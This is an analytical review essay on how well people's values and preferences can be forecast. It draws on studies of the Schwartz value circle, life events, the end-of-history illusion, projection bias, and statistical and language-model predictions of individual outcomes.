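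Among the school students, the plot almost reproduced the circle. Only two pairs of neighbours had swapped places, achievement with power and universalism with benevolence. Each of the smaller samples departed further from the circle. In the three-month study, for instance, students who came to value hedonism more tended to value stimulation less than before (a correlation of −0.26), although the two values are neighbours.

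### How much of the pattern comes from centring

Three of the four samples used centred scores, which guarantee that some values fall when others rise. Bardi and colleagues reply that centring doesn't determine which values fall when a particular one rises. They are right, so their best evidence is the order of the values around the plot. Ten values can form a circle in 181,440 different orders, and only 66 of these are within two swaps of Schwartz's. A random order would therefore come as close to Schwartz's as the school students' did about once in 2,700 tries.

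The two main directions in the plots captured only 33% to 36% of the variation in people's changes. Centring ten scores leaves nine independent directions, so if changes were random, any two would capture about 22% (2/9). The analysis also picks the two directions that capture the most, which would raise the chance figure to roughly 25% in a sample of 811 and 30% in a sample of 120. The school students' 36% is well above chance, but the figures for the British university students are only slightly above it.

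Bardi and colleagues also analysed changes in the rank of each value, which centring doesn't affect. But ranks always add up to the same total, so when one value rises, another has to fall. The Australian survey avoided centring by asking people to pick the most and least important values from a series of lists, but this also forces them to trade values off. The paper cites more useful evidence from a laboratory experiment, in which making people care more or less about one value moved similar values in the same direction and opposing values in the other.

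With only two surveys, researchers can't tell lasting changes from temporary ones. If a frightening week just before the first survey raises both security and conformity, and both are back to normal by the second, their fall will fit the circle. Vecchione, Spagnolo and colleagues (2026), in *Stability and change of basic personal values in mid-to-late adolescence*, instead surveyed 465 Italian students four times between the ages of 15 and 18, using the 19 narrower values, and estimated each student's trend on each value. The trends were related to one another as the circle predicts. Centring is also less of a problem with 19 scores than with ten, because it forces the average correlation down to about −0.06 (−1/18) rather than −0.11.

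The average changes in the Italian study did not follow the circle. Wanting power over other people and wanting to protect nature both became more important, although they are on opposite sides of it. This doesn't contradict the finding about trends, which concerns how each student differed from the average. But using the circle to predict that the group's desire for power would fall as its concern for nature rose would have given the wrong answer.

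The circle is also of limited use for predicting one person's changes. If changes in two neighbouring values, such as security and conformity, correlate at 0.2, changes in one explain only 4% of the variance in changes in the other. Knowing exactly how much Ada's security would rise would therefore help little in predicting how her conformity would change, and a real forecaster wouldn't know the rise in security.

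### People whose values fit the circle poorly

A child who rates achievement very high and power, its neighbour on the circle, very low has priorities that fit the circle badly. In *Value incoherence precedes value change*, Daniel, Bardi and colleagues (2024) tested whether such children's values changed more than other children's. They used 13 samples from six countries, with 7,126 children and adolescents. They calculated how far each child's first answers departed from the circle, then measured how much the child's values changed later.

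The children whose values fitted worst tended to change most. Misfit with Schwartz's theoretical circle correlated with later change at 0.15 to 0.20, depending on how the researchers measured change. The correlation was 0.29 to 0.40 for misfit with the arrangement typical of the child's own sample. Misfit therefore accounts for between 2% and 16% of the differences in how much children changed.

Careless answers could produce the same result. A child who ticks boxes at random will fit the circle badly and will also seem to have changed a great deal by the next survey. Consistent with this, the correlations were somewhat higher when the researchers subtracted the first answers from the second (0.20 to 0.40) than when they reduced the effect of error by estimating trends from three or more surveys (0.15 to 0.29). Even if misfit does lead to change, it can only help a forecaster judge how uncertain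 to be about a child's future values. Daniel and colleagues did not predict which way each child's values would move.

### How an event could change someone's values

*The Dual Route to Value Change* (Bardi and Goodwin, 2011) describes an automatic and an effortful route to value change. On the automatic route, something in a person's surroundings brings a value to mind without their noticing. In one study, Chinese people fluent in English gave more weight to individualistic values when they completed a questionnaire in English than others who completed it in Chinese. Immigrants hear the new language every day, which might gradually strengthen the values that go with it.

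On the effortful route, an event leads someone to question a value. Many people have never thought much about why they hold their values, so they may have few arguments ready to defend them. But direct persuasion often fails because people notice it and resist.

Bardi and Goodwin expect most changes by either route to be temporary, because people tend to notice and remember what fits their existing values. A change is more likely to last if the same cues or challenges recur, as they do for immigrants and new parents. Occasionally a single event can produce a lasting change if it makes the person think hard.

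They also suggest which way values will move. People come to care more about values that their surroundings reward and less about values they can no longer pursue. Security is an exception, because people who lack it want it more. These predictions are useful, but under the model, values can also change because people identify with a new group or want their values to match their behaviour. The model does not specify which influence will prevail when they conflict.

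### Choosing an event and being changed by it

If police officers value conformity more than other people, police work may have changed them, or people who already valued conformity may have been more likely to join. To separate these explanations, Bardi, Buchanan and colleagues measured people's values near the start of a life transition and then followed them through it (*Value Stability and Change during Self-Chosen Life Transitions*, 2014).

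| Transition | People followed | Differences at the start | Later change towards the new setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Police training in England, 9 months | 39 trainees | More conformity and power, less self-direction than other Britons of similar age | None detected |
| University in England, 2 years | 131 psychology and 65 business students | Psychology students higher on benevolence and universalism, lower on power | None detected overall |
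| Migration from Poland to Britain, 18 months | 151 migrants | Six of eight expected differences from people in Poland | Overall priorities became more like those of Britons |

The trainees first reported their values in their second week, before they had worked on the streets. Their values already suited the job and suited it no better nine months later. But the study included only 39 people, so it could easily have missed a modest change. The evidence about students is stronger because the researchers also surveyed applicants 8 to 11 months before their courses began. Those planning to study business already rated power 1.29 points higher on a nine-point scale than those planning to study psychology.

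Work may still change people's values gradually. Bardi and Goodwin cite a study in which people whose jobs required independent judgement had become more self-directed ten years later. In *How Do Tech-Workers' Values and Politics Evolve?*, Be’ery, Epstein and Sulitzeanu-Kenan are using a long German panel to follow people from before university into technology jobs. This should help to show when tech workers' distinctive values appear.

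The Polish migrants changed most clearly. When they arrived, the difference between them and Britons accounted for 31% of the variance in the two groups' priorities, which fell to 26% after nine months and 16% after eighteen. (The paper labels these figures *d*, the usual symbol for a difference in standard deviations, but they match the formula for a share of variance.) Yet the migrants' centred scores on the two values that changed most clearly show that they did not simply move from the Polish average towards the British one.

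| Value | People in Poland | People in Britain | Migrants on arrival | Migrants after 18 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | 0.24 | 0.48 | 0.41 | 0.66 |
| Power | −0.67 | −0.93 | −1.39 | −1.08 |

Polish migrants arrived in Britain caring even less about power than Britons did, and then came to care more about it. Britons care less about power than Poles do, so the obvious forecast was the opposite change. The importance the migrants placed on self-direction started near the British level and went past it. The researchers did not follow a group of Poles who stayed at home, so some of these changes may reflect the financial crisis of those years, or a return to normal after the upheaval of moving.

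### Becoming a parent

Parents, too, differ from other people before they have children. In *The motivational foundations of childbearing*, Tartakovsky and Mizrahi (2025) surveyed 1,122 childless Israelis aged 18 to 35. Those who cared more about tradition and about looking after people close to them, and less about self-direction, felt more positive about having children. PsyPost's *Mothers are less likely to endorse status related life goals* describes a study in which women who later became mothers already cared less about improving their status than those who did not. A researcher who compared the two groups only after the births could have mistaken this difference for an effect of motherhood.

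*Stability and change of spirituality following childbirth* deals with this problem by matching first-time parents in a Swiss panel with similar people who had no children, and with people who were already parents. The new parents' spirituality did not change on average over three years, but the differences among first-time mothers grew slightly. Having a child may have made some of them more spiritual and others less. If so, an expectant mother would not know which group she will join, which is the difficulty L. A. Paul describes.

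New parents may change more on questions closer to their daily lives. *Attitudes to work and parenthood* uses three surveys of the same young Swedes and finds that events such as moving in with a partner or having a child shifted their attitudes to parenthood and to work in opposite directions. This looks like the kind of trade-off the circle describes, although these are attitudes and not broad values.

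### Larger tests of life events

The most thorough test of whether life events change people in a common direction is a study of political beliefs. Keskintürk examined six transitions (marriage, a first child, the end of a marriage, a first job, unemployment and retirement) and 40 measures of political belief in German, Swiss and British panels. Keskintürk compared people who went through an event with similar people who had not. For example, if new parents' average score on a question rises by 0.03 and that of similar childless people rises by 0.02, the estimated effect of having a first child is 0.01.

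That was also the median size of the effects Keskintürk found, on a scale from 0 to 1. Of the 240 estimates, 43 were statistically significant, when about 12 would be expected by chance if no event had any effect. Most of the larger effects followed a first job, after which people's views on immigration shifted by 0.08 to 0.10 and their trust in others fell. People with little or moderate interest in politics changed their answers to one question about foreigners' opportunities, but the most interested people did not. Some effects of marriage, parenthood and separation on views about gender roles appeared only after several years, so a short study would miss them.

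The typical change in people's answers during these panels was 0.14, and a third of the changes were larger than 0.25, although part of this must be measurement error. But the events did little to move people's answers in the same direction.

Bardi and colleagues gave each person in their Australian sample a score for the events of the previous two years, with 100 points for the death of a spouse and 20 for changing schools. People with higher scores had changed more (a correlation of 0.25, or about 6% of the variance), but the scores did not predict which values would rise. The scores predicted the amount of change in only one value, tradition, and did not predict whether it would rise or fall. The researchers suggest that a shock might make one person more devout and lead another to lose their faith.

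*Continuity and Change in Values in Midlife* reports no link between life events and changes in values over nine years. But people's answers in that study correlated at only 0.13 to 0.23 over time, so noise could have hidden a real effect.

Psychologists who study personality traits have had similar trouble. Oeltjen and Kandler (2026), in *Individual Differences in the Effects of Life Events on Personality Trait Change*, describe earlier findings about life events as weak and hard to replicate. In their own study of 623 people, the effects of events on traits depended on the person's age and gender, how long ago the event happened, and how the person saw it. A forecaster usually can't know beforehand how someone will see an event.

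### War, attacks and economic crises

Danger and hardship move values in a more predictable direction. *Exploring shifts in values among urban Senegalese* and *Changes in values and well-being amidst the COVID-19 pandemic in Poland* summarise earlier findings on young people during three crises.

| Event | Became more important | Became less important |
|---|---|---|
| September 11 attacks (young people in Finland) | Security | Stimulation |
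| 2006 Israel–Lebanon war (young Israelis) | Security, tradition, power | Benevolence, universalism, self-direction, stimulation, hedonism |
| 2008 financial crisis (young people) | Security, tradition, conformity, benevolence | Self-direction, stimulation, hedonism |

Security rose and stimulation fell each time, as Bardi and Goodwin's account of threat would predict. The circle fits these changes fairly well, but a forecaster could not have used it to predict the changes in benevolence, which fell during the war and rose during the financial crisis.

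Several of these changes soon faded. In Finland, the importance people placed on security returned to its earlier level shortly after the attacks. *Changes in value priorities due to the COVID-19 pandemic* reports that participants in Poland valued security more two weeks into the first lockdown, but that the increase had shrunk by the fourth week. *Shared dysphoric experiences activate identity fusion, but not forever* reports that Ukrainians identified more strongly with their country and with democracy at the start of the war than before it, but that this identification weakened as the war continued.

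A change that fits the circle can also be temporary. According to *Value dynamics and interpersonal tension among astronauts during International Space Station missions*, the importance astronauts placed on power and pleasure rose and then fell during a mission, while their benevolence fell and then recovered.

Researchers can rarely find a control group for a national crisis, because everyone in the country lives through it. The Finnish and Ukrainian researchers also surveyed different people before and after the event, so some of the differences may come from who took part.

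### What knowing the event is worth

The Polish migrants are a favourable case for a forecaster, because nearly everything in their lives changed and their average values moved. Even so, knowing the average change would not have helped much in predicting how each migrant would change. The skill formula for age trends, m² ÷ (m² + s²), applies here too, with m as the migrants' average change and s as the spread around it. The test statistic that researchers report for an average change, F, equals n × m² ÷ s² for n people, so

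skill = F ÷ (F + n)

Self-direction and power were the values that changed most clearly among the 151 migrants. F was 9.57 for self-direction and 25.42 for power, which gives skills of 0.06 and 0.14, assuming the forecaster already knew the migrants' average change. A forecaster who relied on the difference between Poland and Britain would have got the direction wrong for power and done worse than by forecasting no change.

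Knowing about a life event would usually improve predictions of a person's political beliefs by a negligible amount. If an event has an effect of 0.01 and individual changes have a standard deviation of 0.2, knowing about the event reduces the squared prediction error by about 0.25%.

A life event can still help a forecaster estimate a person's values if nobody has measured them. A forecaster who knows only that Ada has just joined the police should expect her to value conformity more than most people her age, whether or not the job will change her. Knowing about her job helps much less if she has already filled in a values questionnaire.

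A forecaster looking decades ahead would also have to predict the event. Age helps predict some events. In Keskintürk's panels, people mostly started families in early adulthood, whereas unemployment and the end of a marriage could come at almost any age. Values also help predict events. *Implications of the Theory of Basic Human Values* reviews studies that followed Americans over time. In these studies, people who preferred a career to a family married later, and those who put more weight on careers and luxury goods were slower to have children.

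Such clues give only a probability, so they help the forecaster less than knowing what will happen. Suppose that moving abroad raises self-direction by an average of m, that people who stay don't change on average, and that Ada has a 30% chance of moving. The best forecast is a rise of 0.3m, which reduces the expected squared error by 0.09m² compared with forecasting no change. Knowing whether she would move would reduce it by an average of 0.3m². The probability alone therefore provides 30% of the benefit of knowing, and even the full benefit is small.

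The events that are easiest to predict from a person's values may change those values least, since someone who joins the police because they value conformity already values much of what the job would teach them to value. A war can move a whole population's values in a fairly predictable direction, but few people could predict twenty years in advance whether Ada will experience one. Its effect on her may also have worn off by the time she is 60.

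## How well people forecast their own values

One way to predict what Ada will value at 60 is to ask her. She knows what she plans to do and which people she admires, and a values questionnaire may not capture any of this. People rely on such forecasts when they choose a career or write instructions for their future medical care. But Ada's forecast helps only if it is more accurate than the guess that she will answer as she does today. Most researchers have tested whether people expect to change as much as they actually do, not whether their forecasts are more accurate than this guess.

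### The end-of-history illusion

In *The End of History Illusion*, Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2013) reported that people of all ages believe they have changed a lot in the past but will change relatively little in the future. The researchers surveyed more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68, about 80% of them women, and recruited nearly all of them through the website of a French television show.

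In the main studies of personality and values, participants first described themselves as they were at the time. The researchers then randomly assigned some of them, the predictors, to answer again as they expected to in ten years, and the others, the reporters, to answer as they would have ten years earlier. The researchers measured change as the size of the difference between a person's two sets of answers, regardless of direction.

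The researchers then compared the predictions of people at each age with the memories of people ten years older. For example, the predictions of 30-year-olds and the memories of 40-year-olds both cover ages 30 to 40. People tend to change less as they get older, so a 40-year-old who expects less change in the next decade than in the last may well be right. Comparing predictions and memories of the same decade of life is therefore fairer.

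| Subject | People | What they described | Gap between predictors and reporters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personality | 7,519 | Five broad traits | Predictors expected less change, by a similar amount at all ages |
| Values | 2,717 | The importance of Schwartz's ten values | Predictors expected less change; the gap was smaller among older people but still present after 50 |
| Preferences | 7,130 | Whether their best friend and favourite music, food, hobby and type of holiday had changed or would change | As for values |

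In a smaller experiment with 170 people, some named their favourite band and said they would pay $129 on average now to see it perform in ten years. Others named their favourite band from ten years earlier and said they would pay $80 on average to see it in the coming week. Quoidbach and colleagues conclude that people overpay for future pleasures because they expect their tastes to last.

Researchers suggest two reasons why people underestimate how much they will change. People like who they are and may not want to think that they will change. They also find it harder to imagine a change than to remember one, and may take this difficulty as a sign that change is unlikely. Americans seem particularly prone to this illusion, according to *We think we've changed more in the past than we will change* (Young, 2021).

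### Could memory explain the gap?

The main studies did not follow anyone for ten years. Jarrett (2013) pointed out in *"The end of history illusion" illusion* that the people who predicted how much they would change might have been right, and those who reported how much they had changed might have exaggerated.

Quoidbach and colleagues anticipated this objection and compared their results with a panel of 3,808 Americans who had completed a personality questionnaire twice, about a decade apart. On a measure of agreement where 1 means no change, the panel's two sets of answers scored 0.52, the reporters' present and remembered answers 0.51, and the predictors' present and expected answers 0.65. This suggests that the reporters remembered accurately and the predictors expected too little change.

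However, the panel members answered a different questionnaire, and did so on two occasions, whereas each predictor gave both sets of answers in one sitting. The panel's correlation of 0.52 therefore reflects measurement error as well as real change. Suppose that panel members' answers would have correlated at only 0.8 if they had repeated the questionnaire after two weeks. Dividing 0.52 by 0.8 gives 0.65, the correlation the predictors expected. The assumption of 0.8 is reasonable for a short questionnaire. *A Longitudinal Study of Differences between Predicted, Actual, and Remembered Personal Change* (Molouki, Bartels and Urminsky, 2017) found two-week correlations of 0.80 for a five-item personality measure and 0.92 for a ten-item one.

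### Expecting to change without knowing how

A more serious objection is that someone may expect to change but not know in which direction. Suppose Ada is certain that her security score will move by two points in the next ten years, and thinks a rise and a fall equally likely. Then

expected change = (0.5 × 2) + (0.5 × −2) = 0

expected distance = (0.5 × 2) + (0.5 × 2) = 2

If she has to give a single future score, her present score is a sensible choice. The researchers would then record that she expects no change. Ten years later she would report a change of two points and appear to have had the illusion, even though she had known how far her score would move.

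Knowing the average trend would help her only a little. In the earlier example, security rises by 0.2 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.8. The best single forecast is a rise of 0.2, but people move about 0.66 on average, up or down, so even perfectly rational forecasters would seem to underestimate change by more than two thirds.

Quoidbach and colleagues tried to deal with this by asking another 1,163 people how much they had "changed as a person" in the last ten years, or would change in the next ten. People still predicted less change than those ten years older reported. This is good evidence for the illusion, because the question doesn't ask for a direction of change. But the question is vague and covers the whole person, and the team ran no such check for values.

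The study of preferences has a similar problem, because participants only had to say whether each favourite would be the same or different. If a man thinks that each of his five favourites has a 40% chance of changing, "the same" is the best answer every time, so he will predict no changes even though he expects two on average.

The concert experiment is harder to interpret. Jarrett notes that people pricing a former favourite might already have seen the band many times or disliked its later albums. People pricing a current favourite could not know how its next ten years would go.

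### The dispute over life satisfaction

A better test records people's forecasts and later compares them with what happened. Members of the American panel that Quoidbach and colleagues had used for comparison also rated their lives from 0 (the worst possible) to 10 (the best possible) for the present, ten years earlier and ten years ahead. Life satisfaction is not a value, but the argument over these ratings shows how much conclusions about people's forecasts depend on how change is measured.

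Harris and Busseri (2019), in *Is there an ‘end of history illusion’ for life satisfaction?*, analysed 2,390 people who answered three surveys about nine years apart. At the second survey, when their average age was 55, they rated their lives at 7.98 on average and expected 8.20 in ten years. At the third, they rated their lives at 7.94. Younger and middle-aged people expected too much improvement, and people over 60 expected too much decline. Regardless of direction, 38% of people predicted the right amount of change, 26% predicted too much and 36% too little. Harris and Busseri concluded that the illusion did not describe most people.

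Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2020), in *Your life satisfaction will change more than you think*, used the same panel but reached the opposite conclusion. They found that people's ratings changed by an average of 0.15 points more than they had predicted. They argue that the average rating can stay about the same while each person's rating rises and falls. Busseri and Harris (2020) replied in *Life satisfaction and the ‘end of history illusion’* that the direction of each person's change matters. They obtained both results from their original 2,390 people.

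| Measure | Predicted | Actual | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average distance, ignoring direction | 0.82 | 0.97 | People expected too little change |
| Average change, counting falls as negative | +0.22 | −0.04 | People expected too much improvement |

An invented example with three people shows how both can be true.

| Person | Predicted change | Actual change |
|---|---|---|
| Ada | +1 | +3 |
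| Ben | +1 | −3 |
| Cleo | +1 | 0 |

On average they predict a rise of 1, and the actual average change is 0, so together they are too optimistic. But the average distance they predict is 1 and the average distance they move is 2, so they also expect too little change. (Cleo, taken alone, expected too much.)

The gap in distance is also open to the objection about measurement error, which could easily account for 0.15 points on an 11-point scale.

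Neither measure shows whether the forecasts were any use. The correlations that Harris and Busseri report make a rough check possible.

| Information available at the second survey | Correlation with the rating at the third survey |
|---|---|
| Present rating | 0.52 |
| Rating from the first survey, nine years earlier | 0.45 |
| The person's own forecast | 0.36 |

People's forecasts were a worse guide to their later ratings of their lives than the ratings they had given 18 years earlier. The forecasts' squared errors were about 55% larger than those from assuming that everyone's present rating would stay the same (a skill of about −0.55). The present rating alone explains 27% of the variance in the later one. Adding the person's forecast raises this by less than half a percentage point, while adding the rating from the first survey raises it to about 33%.

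### Following forecasts of personality and values

Molouki and colleagues compared people's forecasts of their values with their later ratings, though only over short periods. They surveyed 155 American college students twice, a year apart. They also surveyed 203 graduating students twice, four months apart. In the first survey, the students rated their personality and the importance of Schwartz's ten values, and predicted the ratings they would give in the second. In the second survey, they rated themselves again and tried to recall their original answers. The graduating students also predicted and recalled their scores on a general-knowledge quiz.

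When the researchers ignored the direction of change and averaged all the measures, the students predicted slightly less change than they later recalled, by 0.18 standard deviations. This repeats the 2013 result with the same people both predicting and recalling change. Measured change exceeded predicted change by 0.72 standard deviations and recalled change by 0.51, so there was no sign that memory exaggerated change.

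Some of the measured change must be error, however. Only the ten-item personality questionnaire did not fit the general pattern, and it was the more reliable of the two personality measures. This is what one would expect if noise caused much of the apparent underestimation on the other measures.

The students also predicted more improvement than occurred, by an average of 0.22 standard deviations across the measures. Molouki and colleagues defined improvement by asking 100 other people how they would feel if each trait or value increased. These people welcomed an increase in every trait and in every value except conformity, so "improvement" in values meant caring more about nearly everything, including both power and benevolence, which are on opposite sides of the value circle.

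The personality ratings in the one-year study, on a scale from 0 to 100, show where the errors came from.

| Students | Number | Average predicted change | Average actual change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores fell | 78 | +3.6 | −12.3 |
| Scores rose | 77 | +7.7 | +13.1 |

Using squared errors, I calculate from these averages and their reported spreads that the forecasts' skill against "no change" was about 0.01. The students would have done almost as well by repeating their present answers. Much of the problem was that they were too optimistic as a group. Lowering every forecast by 5.3 points would have raised the skill to about 0.11, although nobody could have known the right correction in advance.

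The students who later improved had at least predicted more improvement than the others. This may not all be foresight, because a student who answered the first questionnaire on a bad day could correctly predict a higher score next time without knowing anything about how she would develop. Molouki and colleagues found the same imbalance for values, with larger errors among people whose scores fell than among those whose scores rose.

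### Projection bias

Economists have a related explanation for poor self-forecasts. George Loewenstein, Ted O'Donoghue and Matthew Rabin proposed in 2003 that people understand which way their tastes will change but underestimate how far, a tendency they called projection bias. In its simplest form,

predicted value = (1 − α) × value given future tastes + α × value given present tastes

where α (alpha) is between 0 and 1. At 0 the person predicts correctly, and at 1 they assume that their tastes will not change at all. Someone who shops for the week while hungry may buy too much because she partly projects her present hunger onto the days ahead.

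The concert experiment tests the same idea. Suppose seeing a band in ten years would be worth $130 to a fan if her tastes stayed the same, but her tastes will change and it will be worth only $80. With an α of 0.4, she will predict a value of (0.6 × 80) + (0.4 × 130), or $100, and may overpay by $20. Projection bias would explain the higher prices for current favourites, although Jarrett's objections apply to this interpretation too.

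The formula fits only half of Molouki and colleagues' students. Those whose personality scores rose had predicted 59% of the rise, which corresponds to an α of 0.41. But those whose scores fell had predicted a rise, and no α between 0 and 1 can turn a fall into a rise. Wishful thinking explains their forecasts better. (Sorting students by their measured change exaggerates the contrast, because a student whose first answers were too high by chance is likely to end up among those whose scores fell.)

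### Which way people expect their values to move

Foad and colleagues asked directly whether people expected particular values to rise or fall, which the 2013 study of values did not report. In four studies, 934 people in Britain rated the importance of values in their past, present and future. The first three studies involved 414 students, most of them women and about 20 years old.

The students thought that self-transcendence, self-enhancement and openness had become more important to them and would keep becoming more important. They saw little overall change in conservation. They expected to care more about both other people's welfare and their own success, although these values conflict on Schwartz's circle. They also saw self-enhancement rising relative to their other values between past and future, and conservation falling.

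This is nearly the reverse of what happened to most young adults in the German and Dutch panels, where self-enhancement fell and conservation, on most measures, rose. A forecaster who relied on the students' expectations could have done worse than one who assumed no change. But Foad and colleagues did not follow the students over time, and many of the students may have been thinking of the next few years, when they would be starting careers. In the Italian panel, power did become more important to people in their twenties.

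The fourth study surveyed 520 members of the public aged 18 to 65. Their forecasts for a date ten years away did not detectably differ from forecasts for a date they chose themselves. People in every age group except the oldest expected self-transcendence to become more important to them. Older people's answers showed some signs of the trade-offs between values that the students had ignored.

Asking about the future may also change what people say about the present. In one of the student studies, some participants rated only their present values, while others rated their past, present and future values side by side. The second group's present ratings of openness were almost a point higher on a nine-point scale (5.02 against 4.03). To rule out this effect, researchers need to record present values before they mention the future, as Molouki and colleagues did.

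People may base these forecasts partly on what they believe about human development in general. *Normative based beliefs as a basis for perceived changes in personality traits* reports that adults aged 18 to 40 thought they had become more open and extraverted over the last ten years but expected no further change in either trait. These beliefs roughly match how the traits change on average in long-term studies. So a person who expects little change may be relying on a sensible belief about how people their age usually change.

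Wright, Krämer and colleagues (2026), in *Personality traits are less stable than people think*, asked 887 Americans how much 25 characteristics change, on average, between the ages of 15 and 90, and compared their answers with data from eight panels totalling 166,971 people. The participants' ratings matched the actual differences in how much the characteristics change fairly well, with a correlation of 0.59, but they underestimated how much personality traits change compared with characteristics such as self-esteem and life satisfaction. The participants were not forecasting their own lives, and the study did not include Schwartz's values.

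Wright and colleagues also show that the size of a change depends on whether one compares the start with the end or adds up the changes along the way. Average satisfaction with leisure fell until midlife and then recovered, ending only 0.11 standard deviations from where it began, but the yearly rises and falls added up to 1.66 standard deviations. Someone who expects to value adventure less while raising children and more after the children leave home could therefore reasonably predict either a large change or none.

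### Forecasts every two weeks

*HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) contains the most detailed record of people forecasting their own preferences, collected while building a test of whether AI models keep up with a user's changing preferences. Over 13 weeks, 160 people completed seven surveys about two weeks apart. Each time, they rated 52 everyday preferences on a seven-point scale. These ranged from concrete ones, such as a liking for spicy food, to ones closer to values, such as willingness to make sacrifices to help others. At the first survey, they also predicted their ratings for each of the next six, and they updated these forecasts as the study went on.

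Participants also described a new experience they had planned for the next two weeks and rated six preferences that it might affect. At the next survey, they rated these preferences again and reported whether the experience had happened. Li and colleagues had complete ratings for 470 experiences that had taken place or were under way. They counted an experience as changing someone's preferences if two to five of the six ratings moved by at least three points. By this measure, 17.5% of the experiences changed preferences (95% confidence interval 13.2% to 21.9%). This percentage depends heavily on how far a rating must move to count.

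| Smallest move counted | Share of events where two to five ratings moved that far |
|---|---|
| 1 point | 69.6% |
| 2 points | 45.7% |
| 3 points | 17.5% |
| 4 points | 6.6% |

Li and colleagues did not compare these people with others who had no such event, so the 17.5% is not evidence that the events caused the changes. If each rating independently had a 13% chance of moving three points within two weeks for unrelated reasons, about 18% of events would meet the definition without having any effect. The dataset includes plans that people cancelled or postponed, which the main estimate leaves out. If the preferences linked to those plans moved just as often, ordinary fluctuation would be the more likely explanation.

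The participants were also an unusual group. All but one were known to be under 40, 80% were single, and 87% worked in data annotation or AI training. Thirteen weeks is too short to show whether a new preference will last, let alone what someone will value decades later.

Li and colleagues used the ratings to decide how often their simulated users should change, and released the forecasts without publishing a score for their accuracy. They suggest using the forecasts to test for projection bias, which should make people predict less change than their later ratings show. But people who don't know which way their preferences will move should also predict less change. A fairer test would take everyone who predicted a rise of, say, one point and calculate their average actual rise. If it was about one point, their forecasts were right on average, even if individual results varied widely. If it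 was two points, they foresaw the direction but underestimated the size of the change, as projection bias implies. If it was close to zero, they would have done better to predict no change.

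## How well statistical and language models forecast individuals

Even if people's own forecasts are hardly better than assuming no change, an outsider with enough data might do better. A statistical model could extend the trend in Ada's past answers. A language model, trained on a vast amount of writing about people's lives, could guess how someone like her tends to change. A fair test would have either model predict what particular people will value years later, then compare its errors with those made by assuming that people will repeat their latest answers or return to the average of their past ones. Most studies have tested the models on an easier task or a different one.

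### What a personal trend adds

The closest thing to this test is *Incremental Predictive Gain from Change*. It divides the differences between people's answers into stable baselines, systematic change and unsystematic change, and judges systematic change by how much it improves predictions of withheld answers. Such a comparison needs one model in which each person has only a baseline and another in which each person can also move away from it in a regular way. If the second model predicts the withheld answers no better than the first, the estimated changes were too small or too irregular to be useful. On several questions in the British Household Panel Study, allowing for systematic change improved the predictions very little, although its importance varied between people and between stages of life.

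Edelmann and colleagues also found little lasting change, but their figures measure how well a model fits the answers used to estimate it. How much a trend helps predict a missing answer depends on the date of that answer.

Suppose researchers survey people once a year for ten years. Stable differences between people account for 64% of the variance in the answers, straight-line personal trends for 6% and fluctuation for 30%. A forecaster can predict a missing answer from the average of the person's ten answers or from a straight line fitted to them. The table gives each method's expected squared error, on a scale where the total variance over the ten years is 1.

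| Missing answer | Error using the person's average | Error using the person's line |
|---|---|---|
| From the exact middle of the panel | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| One year after the panel, trends continue | 0.55 | 0.44 |
| Twenty years after the panel, trends continue | 4.70 | 2.51 |
| Twenty years after the panel, trends stopped when it ended | 0.48 | 5.42 |

Trends would seem worthless if a researcher tested them on answers hidden from the middle of the panel, but would show a skill of 0.20 against the average if the hidden answers came from the next year. A small gain on hidden answers is therefore weak evidence about long forecasts unless those answers come from the end of the panel.

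The bottom row is probably more realistic than the one above it. If the trends continued for another twenty years, the standard deviation of people's true positions would grow to about two and a half times its value at the end of the panel. In the pooled personality studies that Dolan describes, the spread between people stayed about the same throughout life. If values behave the same way, most personal trends must slow, stop or reverse, and a forecaster who extends them for decades will do far worse than one who ignores them.

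The forecaster also has to know whose answers show a real trend, which panel data rarely reveal. For example, Keskintürk and colleagues found that panel answers could not establish whether American support for legalising marijuana grew because a large part of the population became more favourable or because a small group switched sides completely.

### Predicting how lives turn out

More data and better methods might improve these forecasts. The best-known test of that idea, the Fragile Families Challenge, concerned life outcomes rather than values. For *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (2020), Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues gave researchers data on more than 4,000 American families, with nearly 13,000 variables collected between a child's birth and age nine, and asked them to predict six outcomes at age 15. These included the child's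 grades and perseverance, and whether the family had been evicted. The organisers held back the true outcomes for some families to test the predictions.

The 160 teams used methods ranging from simple regression to complex machine learning. The best predictions explained about 20% of the variance in grades and in material hardship, and about 5% in the other four outcomes. These figures measure improvement over the weakest baseline, which is to predict the average for every family. A simple model with four predictors, one of them an earlier measure related to the outcome, did almost as well as the winners.

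Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024), in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, interviewed 40 of the families to find out why so much error remained. They distinguish irreducible error, which would remain even if a model used its information perfectly, from learning error, which arises because a model has too few cases to learn the right rule from. Irreducible error occurs because something that mattered went unrecorded or happened after the last survey. Adding more families would reduce only learning error.

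Values look no harder to predict than grades. In the Dutch panel, answers given twelve years apart correlated at 0.44, so one old answer explains about 19% of the variance in the new one. The best team predicting grades six years ahead explained roughly as much, using thousands of variables. But the old answer predicts the new one only because people mostly keep the same rank relative to others, and it contains almost no information about who will move up or down.

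Language models have since improved on older methods for predicting life events. In *LifeSentence*, Liu, Xi and colleagues (2026) turned the life histories of about 65,000 members of a German panel into short written records and trained a language model on them. The model was three times as good as the best alternative at predicting an event together with its timing. It was also very good at putting past events in order after the researchers removed the dates, but that task tests knowledge of how lives usually go rather than the ability to predict a person's future.

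Better forecasts of events would only slightly improve forecasts of people's values, because most events do not change everyone's values in the same direction.

### A separate model for each person

One way to handle such differences between people is to fit a separate model to each person. Beck and Jackson (2022) did this in *Personalized Prediction of Behaviors and Experiences* with 104 American students, who completed an average of 57 surveys each about their mood, their personality at that moment and what they had been doing. The researchers fitted models to the first three quarters of each student's answers and tested them on the last quarter. The models predicted whether the student would report feeling lonely, procrastinating or studying at the next survey, about four hours later.

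| Outcome | Average accuracy | Average AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | 87% | 0.70–0.76 |
| Procrastination | 82–83% | 0.69–0.70 |
| Studying | 77–79% | 0.63–0.68 |

High accuracy alone is weak evidence of forecasting skill, because always predicting "not lonely" is 90% accurate for someone who feels lonely at one survey in ten. The AUC (area under the curve) avoids this problem. It is the chance that the model rates loneliness as more likely at a survey when a student was lonely than at one when the same student was not. Random guessing would score 0.5. The models therefore forecast better than chance, but only moderately well.

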